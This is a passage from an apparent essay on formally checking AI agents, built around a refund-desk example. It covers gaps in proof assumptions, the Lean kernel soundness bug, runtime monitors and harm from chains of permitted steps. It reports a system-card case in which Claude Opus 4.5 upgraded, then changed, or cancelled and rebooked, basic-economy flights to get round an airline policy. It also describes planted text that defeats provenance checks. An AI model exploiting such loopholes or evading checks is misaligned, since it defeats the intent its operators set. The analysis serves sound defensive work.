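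Deciding in advance does have advantages. A checker examines every action that passes through it, while tax authorities audit only some returns. A checker can also prevent harm that a court couldn't repair later. A court can order a company to pay back a tax refund, but it can't make a leaked customer list secret again or give an investor another chance to sell Lehman shares in time.

Punishment also works differently for AI agents. A company that loses in court pays the penalty itself, and its executives may hesitate next time. An AI agent has no money of its own, so a fine falls on the business that deployed it. The business then has a reason to improve its policy, but the agent will behave differently only if somebody retrains it or changes its instructions.

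The objection about certainty is much weaker for agents, because a shop doesn't owe its refund agent the fair notice that taxpayers can claim. The managers could reject a plan because it defeats the purpose of the refund rule, even if nothing in the rule had warned the agent, provided that customers were treated fairly. They would still need a person or program that can judge whether a plan defeats that purpose.

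A formal checker can't do that judging itself. Hand wrote in the Second Circuit's opinion that "as the articulation of a statute increases, the room for interpretation must contract", and a formal policy leaves no room for interpretation. The refund rule does contain one standard, the supervisor's approval, since nobody has fixed in advance when the supervisor should say yes. But it applies only to single refunds above $100.

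## Effects that the proof does not describe

Most of the tax cases involved rules that failed to express what their authors wanted. A well-written rule can also fail if the program that applies it or the world outside differs from what the proof describes. The best evidence of this comes from operating systems, compilers and databases that developers proved correct and other researchers then attacked and tested.

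### What a successful attack implies

A proof about a program shows that if certain assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, a property P holds:

> (A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) ⇒ P

For the refund checker, P is the claim that no payment above $100 leaves the shop without approval. If the bank statement shows an unapproved refund of $300, P is false. In that case, if the proof is correct, at least one of its assumptions must be false.

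Harm can also occur while P is true, for example, when the agent hands out store credit. In that case, the false assumption is the informal one that P covers what the managers care about.

| Where the assumption lies | What the proof takes for granted | A failure at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as the model describes | A memory fault changes an order number in the list of approvals |
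| Operating system and runtime (the support code a program needs while it runs) | They handle memory, files and messages correctly | After a crash, the system restores an approval that the supervisor had withdrawn |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | "At most 100" becomes "at least 100" |
| Interfaces to unverified code | Other programs interpret data in the same way | The checker sends 6,400 cents and the payment service pays $6,400 |
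| Specification | P expresses what people want | The rule doesn't mention store credit |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | It accepts a proof that overlooks one branch of the code |

The assumptions also limit how much confidence a proof deserves. The chance that P fails is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption is false. With six assumptions that each have a 1% chance of being false, P has at most a 6% chance of failing. In ordinary use the chance may be much lower, because a false assumption often does no harm. But an attacker can look for a false assumption and create the conditions in which it matters.

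### Hardware

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. In 2013 researchers proved that it keeps programs' data confidential under a given security policy. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and the verification took 200,000 lines of proof. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, recounts how an attack called Spectre violated this guarantee about four years later. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If this early work depends on secret data, small differences in running time can reveal the data to an attacker. The proof did not cover running time, so it was still valid, but the secrets were no longer safe.

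A specification that forbids leaks through timing must define them in terms that a tool can check. Böhme explains that a rule against speculative execution that depends on secrets would deal with Spectre, and a rule about the processor's cache would deal with a related attack, Meltdown. Other shortcuts in present or future processors would need their own rules.

Much simpler processors have had similar problems. *Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) studied Sancus and VRASED, two security architectures for small embedded devices that came with formal proofs. Sancus adds hardware to a basic microcontroller to isolate a protected program, called an enclave, from everything else on the device. A later extension provides a formally verified way to interrupt an enclave safely. The paper found discrepancies between the formal model and the implementation that led to a number of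 attacks. *Exceptions Prove the Rule*, by Busi, Degano and colleagues, including Van Bulck and Piessens, deals with leaks that remained in the interrupt mechanism.

*Mind the Gap* explains that an attack can refute a security claim about a real system, while a failed attack gives the claim some support. A proof is conclusive only about a model of the system.

### The compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that if a program compiles and never does anything that C leaves undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the source code does. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines where this guarantee can still fail.

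The verified part of the CompCert compiler ends by producing a list of instructions, which unverified code then prints as text. In a version of CompCert for another processor, the printing code wrote "and" where the list had "nand", which gives the opposite result. The main version printed the inputs to one multiplication instruction in the wrong order. On four processor families, a faulty test in the unverified code for copying memory caused CompCert to produce incorrect programs without warning. Such errors remained for a long time because they affected rarely used instructions or unusual cases.

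Monniaux and Boulmé also describe false assumptions that had not yet caused harm. The specification has to list which registers (the processor's small storage slots) certain instructions overwrite, but on three processor families the lists were incomplete. The omissions seem never to have made CompCert generate incorrect code, because it didn't keep lasting data in the missing registers. But adding a certain standard optimization on two of those families would have made it do so "though all proofs would go through". A change to one part of a system can therefore expose a false assumption in another part without producing an error message.

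Combining verified components creates a similar risk, because two proofs together prove something about the whole system only if one establishes exactly what the other assumes. Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the verified kernel seL4, prefers to compile it with an ordinary compiler and then verify the output. He doesn't rely on CompCert, a verified compiler, because he can't be certain that its assumptions about C match those in seL4's proofs.

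### The runtime

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library. They worked in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of this library. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that an AI agent looking for bugs would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the application code. It did find two bugs outside the proved part:

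- The Lean runtime miscalculated how much memory to set aside for extremely large arrays, so data could overflow the space provided. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct.
- The code that reads archive files trusted a size given in the file without checking it, so a malformed file could crash the program. The developers had proved nothing about this code.

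The clean result for the application code is impressive, but it is not due entirely to the theorem about compression. The theorem does not cover memory, and Lean itself prevents most memory errors that are common in C. The theorem alone would also hold for a program that "compressed" data by copying it. Lean-zip has further proofs about the steps of the compression method, without which the main guarantee would be much weaker than it sounds.

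### Interfaces to unverified code

Verified programs usually rely on a thin layer of ordinary code, often called a shim, to exchange data with the network and the disk. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during a search of more than eight months in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers and has to make the copies agree.

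| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols that keep the copies in agreement (verified) | 0 | None |
| Shim layer and its supporting software | 11 | A server treated a temporary error in opening a file as proof that the file did not exist |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

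In one passage Fonseca and colleagues mention four bugs in verification tools, but they list three, which fits the total of 16.

Of the 11 shim bugs, five involved communication, three involved files and three involved limits on resources such as memory. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. If an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds whenever the network behaves as their model describes, but the protocol did not meet that condition.

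One of the crashes happened in code that a tool had generated directly from verified source. The proof established what the code would compute but not how much memory it would need. When one copy of the data fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the program ran out of stack space, the memory it uses to track unfinished steps.

The tool bugs matter for agents because IronFleet's developers used Dafny, the language in which Moon and Varshney later proved their containment theorem. One bug made IronFleet's build tool report any program as verified if the prover crashed. Another made the bundled prover crash every time. Together they could have led a developer to believe that an incorrect program was correct. Neither bug was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs, and IronFleet's developers fixed both.

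### Specifications and models of the environment

IronFleet's servers discarded repeated requests, although the specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the modified program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and did not consider it an error, because their definition of correctness did not require each request to be carried out exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. A shop that built its refund system on such a server would probably have expected this guarantee, since carrying out a refund request twice means paying the customer twice.

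The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. An assertion was supposed to check that a photo had arrived, but it repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. Moon and Varshney's experiment produced a similar error when an LLM left the tool-call field empty, so the rule about tool calls had nothing to apply to.

A specification that contradicts itself is more dangerous, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. In *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, Jaeger and Hardin (2009) give the example of a number that must equal both 0 and 1. Most tools for the B method, a formal method used in industry, would report this specification as "100% proven". Somebody would find the contradiction when trying to write a program that satisfies the specification, but some security certifications require only the specification. Jaeger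 and Hardin warn that a malicious developer could use such a flaw to deliver a harmful system with a machine-checked proof.

Even a consistent specification can rest on a wrong description of the outside world. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines the payment software that Dubray's own restaurant uses to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company, Finix, in agreement about every charge. Dubray used a model checker, which explores every state a model can reach. The model is a simplified, hand-built description of the code and its surroundings, so the check is not a proof about the code itself.

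The software behaved correctly under the failures it was designed for, such as a lost message. When Dubray enabled five other kinds of failure one at a time, the software violated a required property each time. Altogether, Dubray found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In one, the restaurant accepted a charge of $16.80 for an order of $21.80 and marked the order as paid.

All these tests ran against an emulator, a program that imitates Finix. Dubray then tried Finix's own sandbox, a test version of the service. Each payment request carries a unique key, and if the same key arrives twice, Finix rejects the second request and returns the existing payment's identifier. The restaurant's software looked for that identifier in a part of the reply where Finix doesn't put it, so an entire recovery procedure could never run against the real service.

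The emulator could not reveal this mistake because it came from the same project as the software and contained the same misreading. Dubray calls this a correlated oracle, where an oracle is whatever decides if a result is correct. An exhaustive search of the model could not correct the mistake either, but a single request to the sandbox did. The wrong model had hidden a real fault. It had also made one of the seven gaps look more serious than it was, since the real replies never reached the code that would have lost the charge. Another safeguard kept the payment on file for later verification, so customers were unlikely to lose money.

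An early draft of Dubray's repair also revealed a gap in the requirements. The draft issued refunds automatically, but the register has no separate refund permission for each employee, so all staff would have been able to make refunds. Dubray removed the feature and noted that the formal methods could not have identified this constraint, because it concerns how the restaurant is organized.

### The Lean kernel bug

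All these cases assume that the proof is valid. In Lean, a relatively small program called the kernel checks every proof, no matter how a person or an AI system produced it. A faulty kernel can reopen the evaluation gap because it may accept an invalid proof that a checker has no errors.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the Lean kernel accepted. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains what had happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

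Lean lets users define new data types, some of which contain other types. In one such case, the kernel failed to check a piece of information that the definition supplied but did not use, and the false proof exploited this. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem would follow, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura stresses that the bug was a programming error, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean.

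Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the error, but Kumar's proof sent its definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting this route, but de Moura rejected the idea because an attacker has other ways around the front end, so the kernel must reject bad definitions without help. For the same reason, an agent's checker should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, checks the information that the official kernel missed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the false proof. The proof did pass a week-old version of nanoda, but only by using a second, unrelated bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed shortly before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker,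 lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical about independent checkers. Two days after the fix, he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Soon afterwards, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe another kernel bug that allowed a false proof, and nanoda accepted that proof too. A second checker helps, though less than it would if its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's and nobody were trying to fool both.

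Other proof assistants have had similar bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that Coq, which was used to verify CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. They were not very worried, because CompCert's developers had no wish to deceive anyone and were unlikely to rely on such a bug by accident. This reassurance is weaker when an AI system writes the proof and earns a reward whenever the kernel accepts it.

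By October 2026, Lean came with four additional kernels. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura describes one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent, so confidence in the new kernel depends on the official kernel and on that assumption. De Moura thinks any remaining errors are most likely to be in Lean's compiler or runtime. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes an earlier case consistent with this view, in which Lean marked a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault in a basic text-handling function, although the kernel's logic was sound.

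Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the theorem means something other than what people think. The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version using a form of subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. In effect, this version required two primes whose sum did not exceed the even number, so 3 and 3 worked for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

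### How well the verified parts held up

Few of these faults were in anything that a proof covered, which defenders of formal verification can cite in its favor. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the three systems' protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none. They also reviewed a year of bug reports from four mature systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. An earlier study tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. According to kirancodes.me, none of those 11 were in CompCert's verified optimization steps.

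Fonseca and colleagues' explanation is that one programming mistake is enough to make ordinary software fail. For a verified component to fail, the developers must also make a mistake in the specification or the verifier that hides the first, and this combination is much less likely than a single mistake.

Most of the 16 remaining bugs were where verified and unverified code meet, in parts that typically have only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues could therefore aim their tests at those parts, and the testing tools they built detected 13 of the bugs. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no shim bugs.

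These results are strong evidence that proofs work where developers apply them, but weaker evidence that little can go wrong elsewhere. The three systems were research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so their study may have missed faults in other parts of the trusted base. A perfect proof of every protocol would have prevented only 12 of the 555 bugs reported in the four unverified systems. Most of the other 543 were in data storage and management tools. Böhme concludes that we should assume any sufficiently large system has security flaws, and recommends using each discovered flaw to improve both the system and the method that missed it.

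### When the surroundings include people

An AI agent behind a verified checker depends on a processor, a runtime, a compiler and interfaces to other programs, so all these faults could affect it. Engineers at least know where to look for them. Chapar's developers could have learned from the network protocol's documentation that messages can arrive twice, and one request to Finix was enough to show where the identifier was. People and markets have no such documentation, and they may respond differently the next time.

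A proof about refund calls or messages avoids this difficulty only because it leaves out what those calls or messages cause.

Suppose the refund agent notices several complaints about one brand of kettle and writes to everyone who bought it, warning that it may be dangerous. The checker allows the messages because they are text sent to permitted recipients. Customers post the warning online, a newspaper reports it, and other shops' pricing software cuts the kettle's price. The agent has done a lot of good if the kettle is dangerous, but it has harmed a manufacturer for no reason if the complaints all came from one damaged delivery. The checker's records would be the same in both cases, and every assumption about the software could be true.

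Such harm may also be harder to notice than a software fault. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made a server crash or hang, so an operator could tell that something was wrong. The kettle warning would produce no error message, and the shop might not learn of the problem until it heard from the manufacturer's lawyers.

Simulations can help, but they can have the problem Dubray found. If the same LLM writes the policy and plays the customers in tests, it may misjudge how real customers behave in both roles, and the tests will still pass. Dubray could correct the shared mistake because Finix provides a sandbox in which errors do no harm, but no one provides a sandbox with real customers, newspapers and competitors. The shop can try the agent on a few real customers first, but a small trial would probably not show what happens when a warning reaches thousands of people at once.

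## Harm built from individually permitted steps

An agent can do harm through a series of actions that each obey the rules, even if the checker has no errors and describes the world accurately. Suppose a rule requires approval only for a single refund request above $100. An agent that sends eleven refunds of $90 pays out $990 without approval, because each request is below the limit. To prevent this, someone has to write a rule that covers the whole series, and the checker needs enough information to apply it.

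### One action, one trace or several traces

Rules differ in how much of an agent's behaviour one has to examine to find a violation.

| What the rule concerns | Example at the refund desk | What reveals a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One action | No request exceeds $100 | A request for $101 |
| One trace | No customer receives more than $300 in a week | The list of refunds in one run |
| Several traces | A customer's name does not affect the refund | Two runs that differ only in the name and the refund |

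No single trace can break the rule about names. Giving Ann $40 for a chipped mug breaks it only if Ben would have got $60 for the same mug. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced its title term for requirements on sets of traces. Its examples are secure information flow, which limits what people can learn about secrets by watching a system, and service level agreements, which may promise a certain average response time.

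*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) ranks such requirements by how many traces one has to compare at once. The weekly limit needs one trace and the rule about names needs two, but other requirements need far more. According to *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012), disproving the claim that a program leaks at most q bits of a secret can take 2^q + 1 runs under one measure of leakage, which is 1,025 runs for a limit of 10 bits. Under a measure based on Shannon entropy, no fixed number of runs is always enough.

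A checker without memory can enforce only rules about single actions. However complicated its code, it always gives the same answer for the same action, so it amounts to a fixed list of allowed actions. It accepts actions from that list in any order and any number. Suppose the managers want to enforce the weekly limit of $300. The agent can exceed it with four refunds if the list includes refunds of $90, or with 301 if it includes only refunds of $1. The checker can guarantee the limit only if its list contains no refunds.

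The same argument applies to the order of actions. To stop an agent from emailing outsiders after reading the customer list, a checker without memory would have to forbid either all emails to outsiders or all reading of the list.

Memory helps only if it contains the facts the rule refers to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules in a temporal logic, each requiring an approval or confirmation before a risky type of action, such as a deletion or a payment. They then used an existing monitoring program to check recorded agent runs, including those from AgentDojo.

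| AgentDojo runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking tasks | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel tasks | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The AgentDojo recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that required an earlier approval flagged every risky action, as a simple keyword filter would have done. The false alarms were worst in banking because legitimate banking tasks also move money. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the recordings rather than the logic, and propose twelve fields that a trace should contain before anyone relies on rules about its history.

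### Upgrading before changing flights

Two steps can be enough to get around a rule. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model served customers of a simulated airline. The airline's policy has the gap that Cao's audit also found: it forbids changing basic economy flights but doesn't rule out upgrading the ticket first. Without any instruction to look for loopholes, the model took that route:

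```
basic economy, old flights  --- change flights --->  BLOCKED
        |
        |  change cabin: allowed for every ticket
        v
economy, old flights
        |
        |  change flights: allowed outside basic economy
        v
economy, new flights
        |
        |  change cabin: allowed for every ticket (optional)
        v
basic economy, new flights
```

If the customer takes the optional last step, the ticket ends up the same as if the agent had made the forbidden change directly. Each action is allowed because the rule about flights depends on the ticket's current cabin. The reservation keeps some history, but the upgrade overwrites the only relevant part, the ticket's earlier cabin.

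*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to compile written policies into verified gates for tool calls, gives "basic-economy bookings cannot be modified" as a typical policy. A gate that applied this rule to the booking's current cabin would block a direct flight change but allow one made after an upgrade from basic economy. The benchmark's tools would not block the change either. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some tools in this family of benchmarks are designed to carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it.

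A rule about the whole trace would block the upgrade route:

> If a reservation has been in basic economy at any earlier point, do not change its flights.

The checker can enforce this by permanently marking each basic economy reservation, so that the mark remains after an upgrade. But the rule would also stop customers who upgraded months ago for more legroom and now need a different flight. It would not close the other loophole that Anthropic observed, in which the model cancelled the reservation and made a new one with the desired dates, because the new reservation would have no mark. To close that loophole, the airline would need a rule about the customer's later bookings and would have to decide when two bookings are for the same trip.

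Anthropic found a simpler remedy for its own model, which stopped using these loopholes when the written policy stated that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one. This worked because an LLM can interpret a phrase such as "any path". A formal checker can't use the phrase until somebody translates it into conditions on the trace.

Anthropic's publications judged the upgrade route differently. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution that the benchmark marked as a failure only because nobody had anticipated it, but adds that clever paths around intended limits could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The system card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

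The disagreement is about what the airline wants. If it restricts basic economy tickets to sell more expensive ones, its managers might be pleased when a customer pays for an upgrade, because the customer has bought the flexibility the airline was selling. But if the customer then moves back to basic economy and recovers the difference, the restriction has achieved nothing. Customers' distress, such as over a death in the family, appeared in the model's reasoning, and Anthropic thought empathy was driving the behaviour.

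### Predicting where permitted commands lead

The airline could have found the upgrade route in advance by drawing the diagram and following every permitted action. No such method works for every system. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies whether a sequence of permitted commands can give someone a right they should not have, such as the right to read a private file.

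Their model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out basic operations, each of which adds or removes a right or creates or destroys a subject or an object. A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands leaks it.

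Some cases are easy to settle. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, describe a system in which Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. Only one command grants that right, and whoever uses it must already have the right, so no sequence of commands can give it to anyone.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can settle the question for all systems, because the commands can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In the imitation:

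- Each cell of the tape is a subject, and the rights it has over itself show which symbol the cell holds.
- Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- Another right marks the machine's current position and internal state.
- Each command carries out one move of the machine, and creates a new subject if the machine needs more tape.

A particular right appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

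The question becomes decidable if the commands are more limited, for example if each can perform only one basic operation. A new object then starts with no rights attached, so the commands cannot tell new objects apart, and an algorithm has to consider only a limited number of sequences. Tripunitara and Li found and corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how hard this case is, and the result stands. The case is too narrow for most practical systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

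Safety is also decidable when no command can create anything, because the table then has a finite number of possible contents. With ten subjects, 20 objects and three rights, the table contains 600 yes-or-no entries, which still allow about 4 × 10^180 different tables. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem in this case is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed to solve it probably grows exponentially. Safety can be decided much faster in carefully designed systems. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one in which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size.

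The undecidability theorem does not rule out verifying a particular policy. Harrison and colleagues advise people who verify operating systems to work on restricted or individual cases. The refund desk is an easy case because its agent can't create accounts or grant permissions. An agent that can do both is closer to the general case.

Agents already have tools that change permissions. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that tell an agent how to do a type of task. It describes a document skill that allows the agent to publish a document and to give an outside collaborator permission to edit it. If the agent does both, the collaborator can make edits that immediately become public, an outcome that no single rule in the skill covers.

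Li and colleagues translated each written rule into a forbidden path through the trace, such as a user's request that leads to a deletion with no confirmation in between. They gave agents many ordinary requests and looked for runs that followed a forbidden path. They found violations in 120 of 402 skills. This total also includes cases involving ambiguous rules and scripts that did not follow their documentation, so it does not measure how often harm came from combining safe steps.

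### What a monitor can enforce

A checker that runs alongside an agent only has to stop the current run before it breaks a rule, so it doesn't have to predict every possible sequence of steps. For example, it can refuse any command that would give the agent the right to approve refunds, even if nobody could have worked out in advance whether such a command would ever come up.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes each step a program is about to take and can end the run. The monitor has access to the run so far, but not to what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. An enforceable rule therefore has to be a safety property. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone, because the monitor observes only one, and later steps can't repair a violation, because the run might end before they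 happen.

A monitor with memory can enforce the $300 weekly limit and the rule about upgraded tickets, but not the rule that a customer's name must not affect the refund, because checking that rule requires knowing what would have happened in another run with a different name.

Schneider describes such monitors as automata, which have a set of states and rules for moving between them. An automaton that prevents a program from sending messages after reading a file needs two states. It starts in a state that allows everything, and the first file read moves it to one that forbids sending. If several monitors run together and each can stop the program, they enforce all their rules at once, so a company can write many small rules instead of one large one. Basin et al. (2012) give access rules that depend on past actions as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce.

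A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a service, because it cannot stop time from passing. The automaton also has to recognize every relevant step. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some of them deeply buried, and that the definition of sending has to include them all. This requirement is another form of the effect exclusivity assumption.

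A monitor can sometimes replace a rule about several traces with a stricter rule about a single trace. If every refund must equal the price on the receipt, a customer's name can't affect the amount. But the agent also can't refund part of the price for a small defect. Schneider notes that all monitors intended to prevent information flow work this way, by enforcing a rule that implies the desired one but is not equivalent to it.

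If nobody has defined the harm formally, the monitor also has to judge when it begins. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on conversations in which a user misuses an agent by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Some monitors were good at recognizing the conversation as harmful, but all were poor at locating where the harm began.

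### How the law treats splitting

Legal thresholds have the same weakness as the refund rule. American banks must report large cash deposits to the government, and Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* gives the threshold as $10,000. A person with $27,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000.

Congress has made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. GovInfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* contains the statute, which applies to anyone who causes or tries to cause a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. The maximum prison sentence is normally five years, but FindLaw's text of the same section shows that it rises to ten if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months, so the penalty depends partly on a running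 total.

The ban on splitting deposits to avoid reports depends on purpose. A café that takes in $9,000 in cash every week can legally deposit it, although its deposits may look just like those of someone avoiding reports. A rule based on purpose protects honest customers without giving dishonest ones a new threshold to stay below. But someone has to establish why a person split the money, and a checker given only dates and amounts can't do that.

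American tax courts deal with splitting through the step transaction doctrine, under which they can treat formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the overall result. The economic substance doctrine concerns whether a transaction has any point apart from tax, while the step transaction doctrine concerns where one transaction ends and the next begins. Courts have used three tests to decide whether to combine steps:

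- Under the binding commitment test, they combine steps if the taxpayer was already obliged to take the later ones when the first took place.
- Under the end result test, they combine steps that were all parts of a plan to reach a particular outcome.
- Under the interdependence test, they combine steps if the earlier ones would have been pointless without the later ones.

The tests can give different results on the same facts. The airline's customer could have stopped after the upgrade, so the binding commitment test would treat the two steps as separate. The end result and interdependence tests would probably combine them, because the agent planned the flight change before upgrading the ticket, and the upgrade had no other use.

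Unlike a court, a checker has to decide whether to allow the upgrade before it knows whether a change of flights will follow. The upgrade is harmless at that point, so it is sensible to allow it and keep a record for later decisions.

### Running totals

A running total turns a rule about a series into a test of the next action. Let T be the amount a customer has received this week and L the weekly limit. Before it allows a refund of x, the checker tests whether

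> T + x ≤ L

With a limit L of $300, three refunds of $90 bring the total T to $270. The checker blocks the fourth because it would bring T to $360, so the customer gets $270 without approval instead of $990. It is easy to prove that T stays within L for any sequence of requests, since T starts at zero and no permitted step can take it above L.

It matters when the checker updates the total. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language with a checker whose core functions they verified in Lean. The checker counts each call against a quota before the call reaches the tool. A failed call still counts, because its real outcome may be unknown. For example, an email service might report an error after sending a message. If the failed call didn't count, a retry would send the message again, and the checker would have counted only one of the two emails.

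Counting an action toward a limit only after it runs is weaker than counting it beforehand. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up an agent's bills, describes a limit that stops further calls once the total cost has crossed it, so the call that crosses the limit still goes through. If the refund desk worked this way, a customer who had received exactly $300 could get another $100 before the checker blocked further refunds.

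Quotas also make policies harder to edit. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of a task in which the agent may delete file A once and file B once. The checker goes through the permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. Suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A, this uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the checker blocks the legitimate deletion of B and allows a forbidden second deletion of A.

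Their tool checks whether an edit preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Of 51 test edits they had written, it approved exactly the 21 that did. An edit can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second send.

### Labels that travel with data

Totals suit money and counts. To control information, a checker can attach a label to each piece of data and work out the labels of anything derived from it. In *Agenra*, a label has a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C (such as credentials), and a flag t that is true if the source is trusted. When an operation combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

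> (max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂)

When an agent combines two inputs, the result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, belongs to every category that either input belongs to, and counts as trusted only if both inputs are. If the refund agent adds a public product description to a confidential customer list, the combined document is confidential. The checker can still stop the agent from emailing the document to an outsider, however many steps the agent takes.

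Labels are more precise than a ban on all messages after a file read, which is Schneider's example, because the agent can still send messages that contain nothing from the file. But combining data never lowers its sensitivity, so in a long task most results might become too sensitive to send. The policy therefore needs trusted operations that lower the sensitivity level. In Shivakumar and colleagues' main example, a program extracts the approved fields from a private report and labels the result public. The checker relies on this program, and if the program leaves in a customer's name, the label will be wrong.

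Even a correct label may not be enough. In the same example, the agent is supposed to send the extracted summary to Alice. If the policy requires only that the text be public, the agent could send Alice unrelated public text. Shivakumar and colleagues close this gap with a separate rule about which operation produced the text.

Attackers can also tamper with the history that a rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that check where a value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. One planted line of text defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs that it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying each value to the lookup that produced it. The improved check stopped this attack, detected as many other attacks as before and raised no additional false alarms.

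### Privacy budgets

A running total can even enforce some requirements that concern several traces. Suppose the shop's agent may answer statistical questions about customers but must not reveal anything about an individual. Two permitted questions can together break this rule. If the answers show that 312 customers asked for a refund last month, and that 311 customers other than Ann did, then Ann asked for one.

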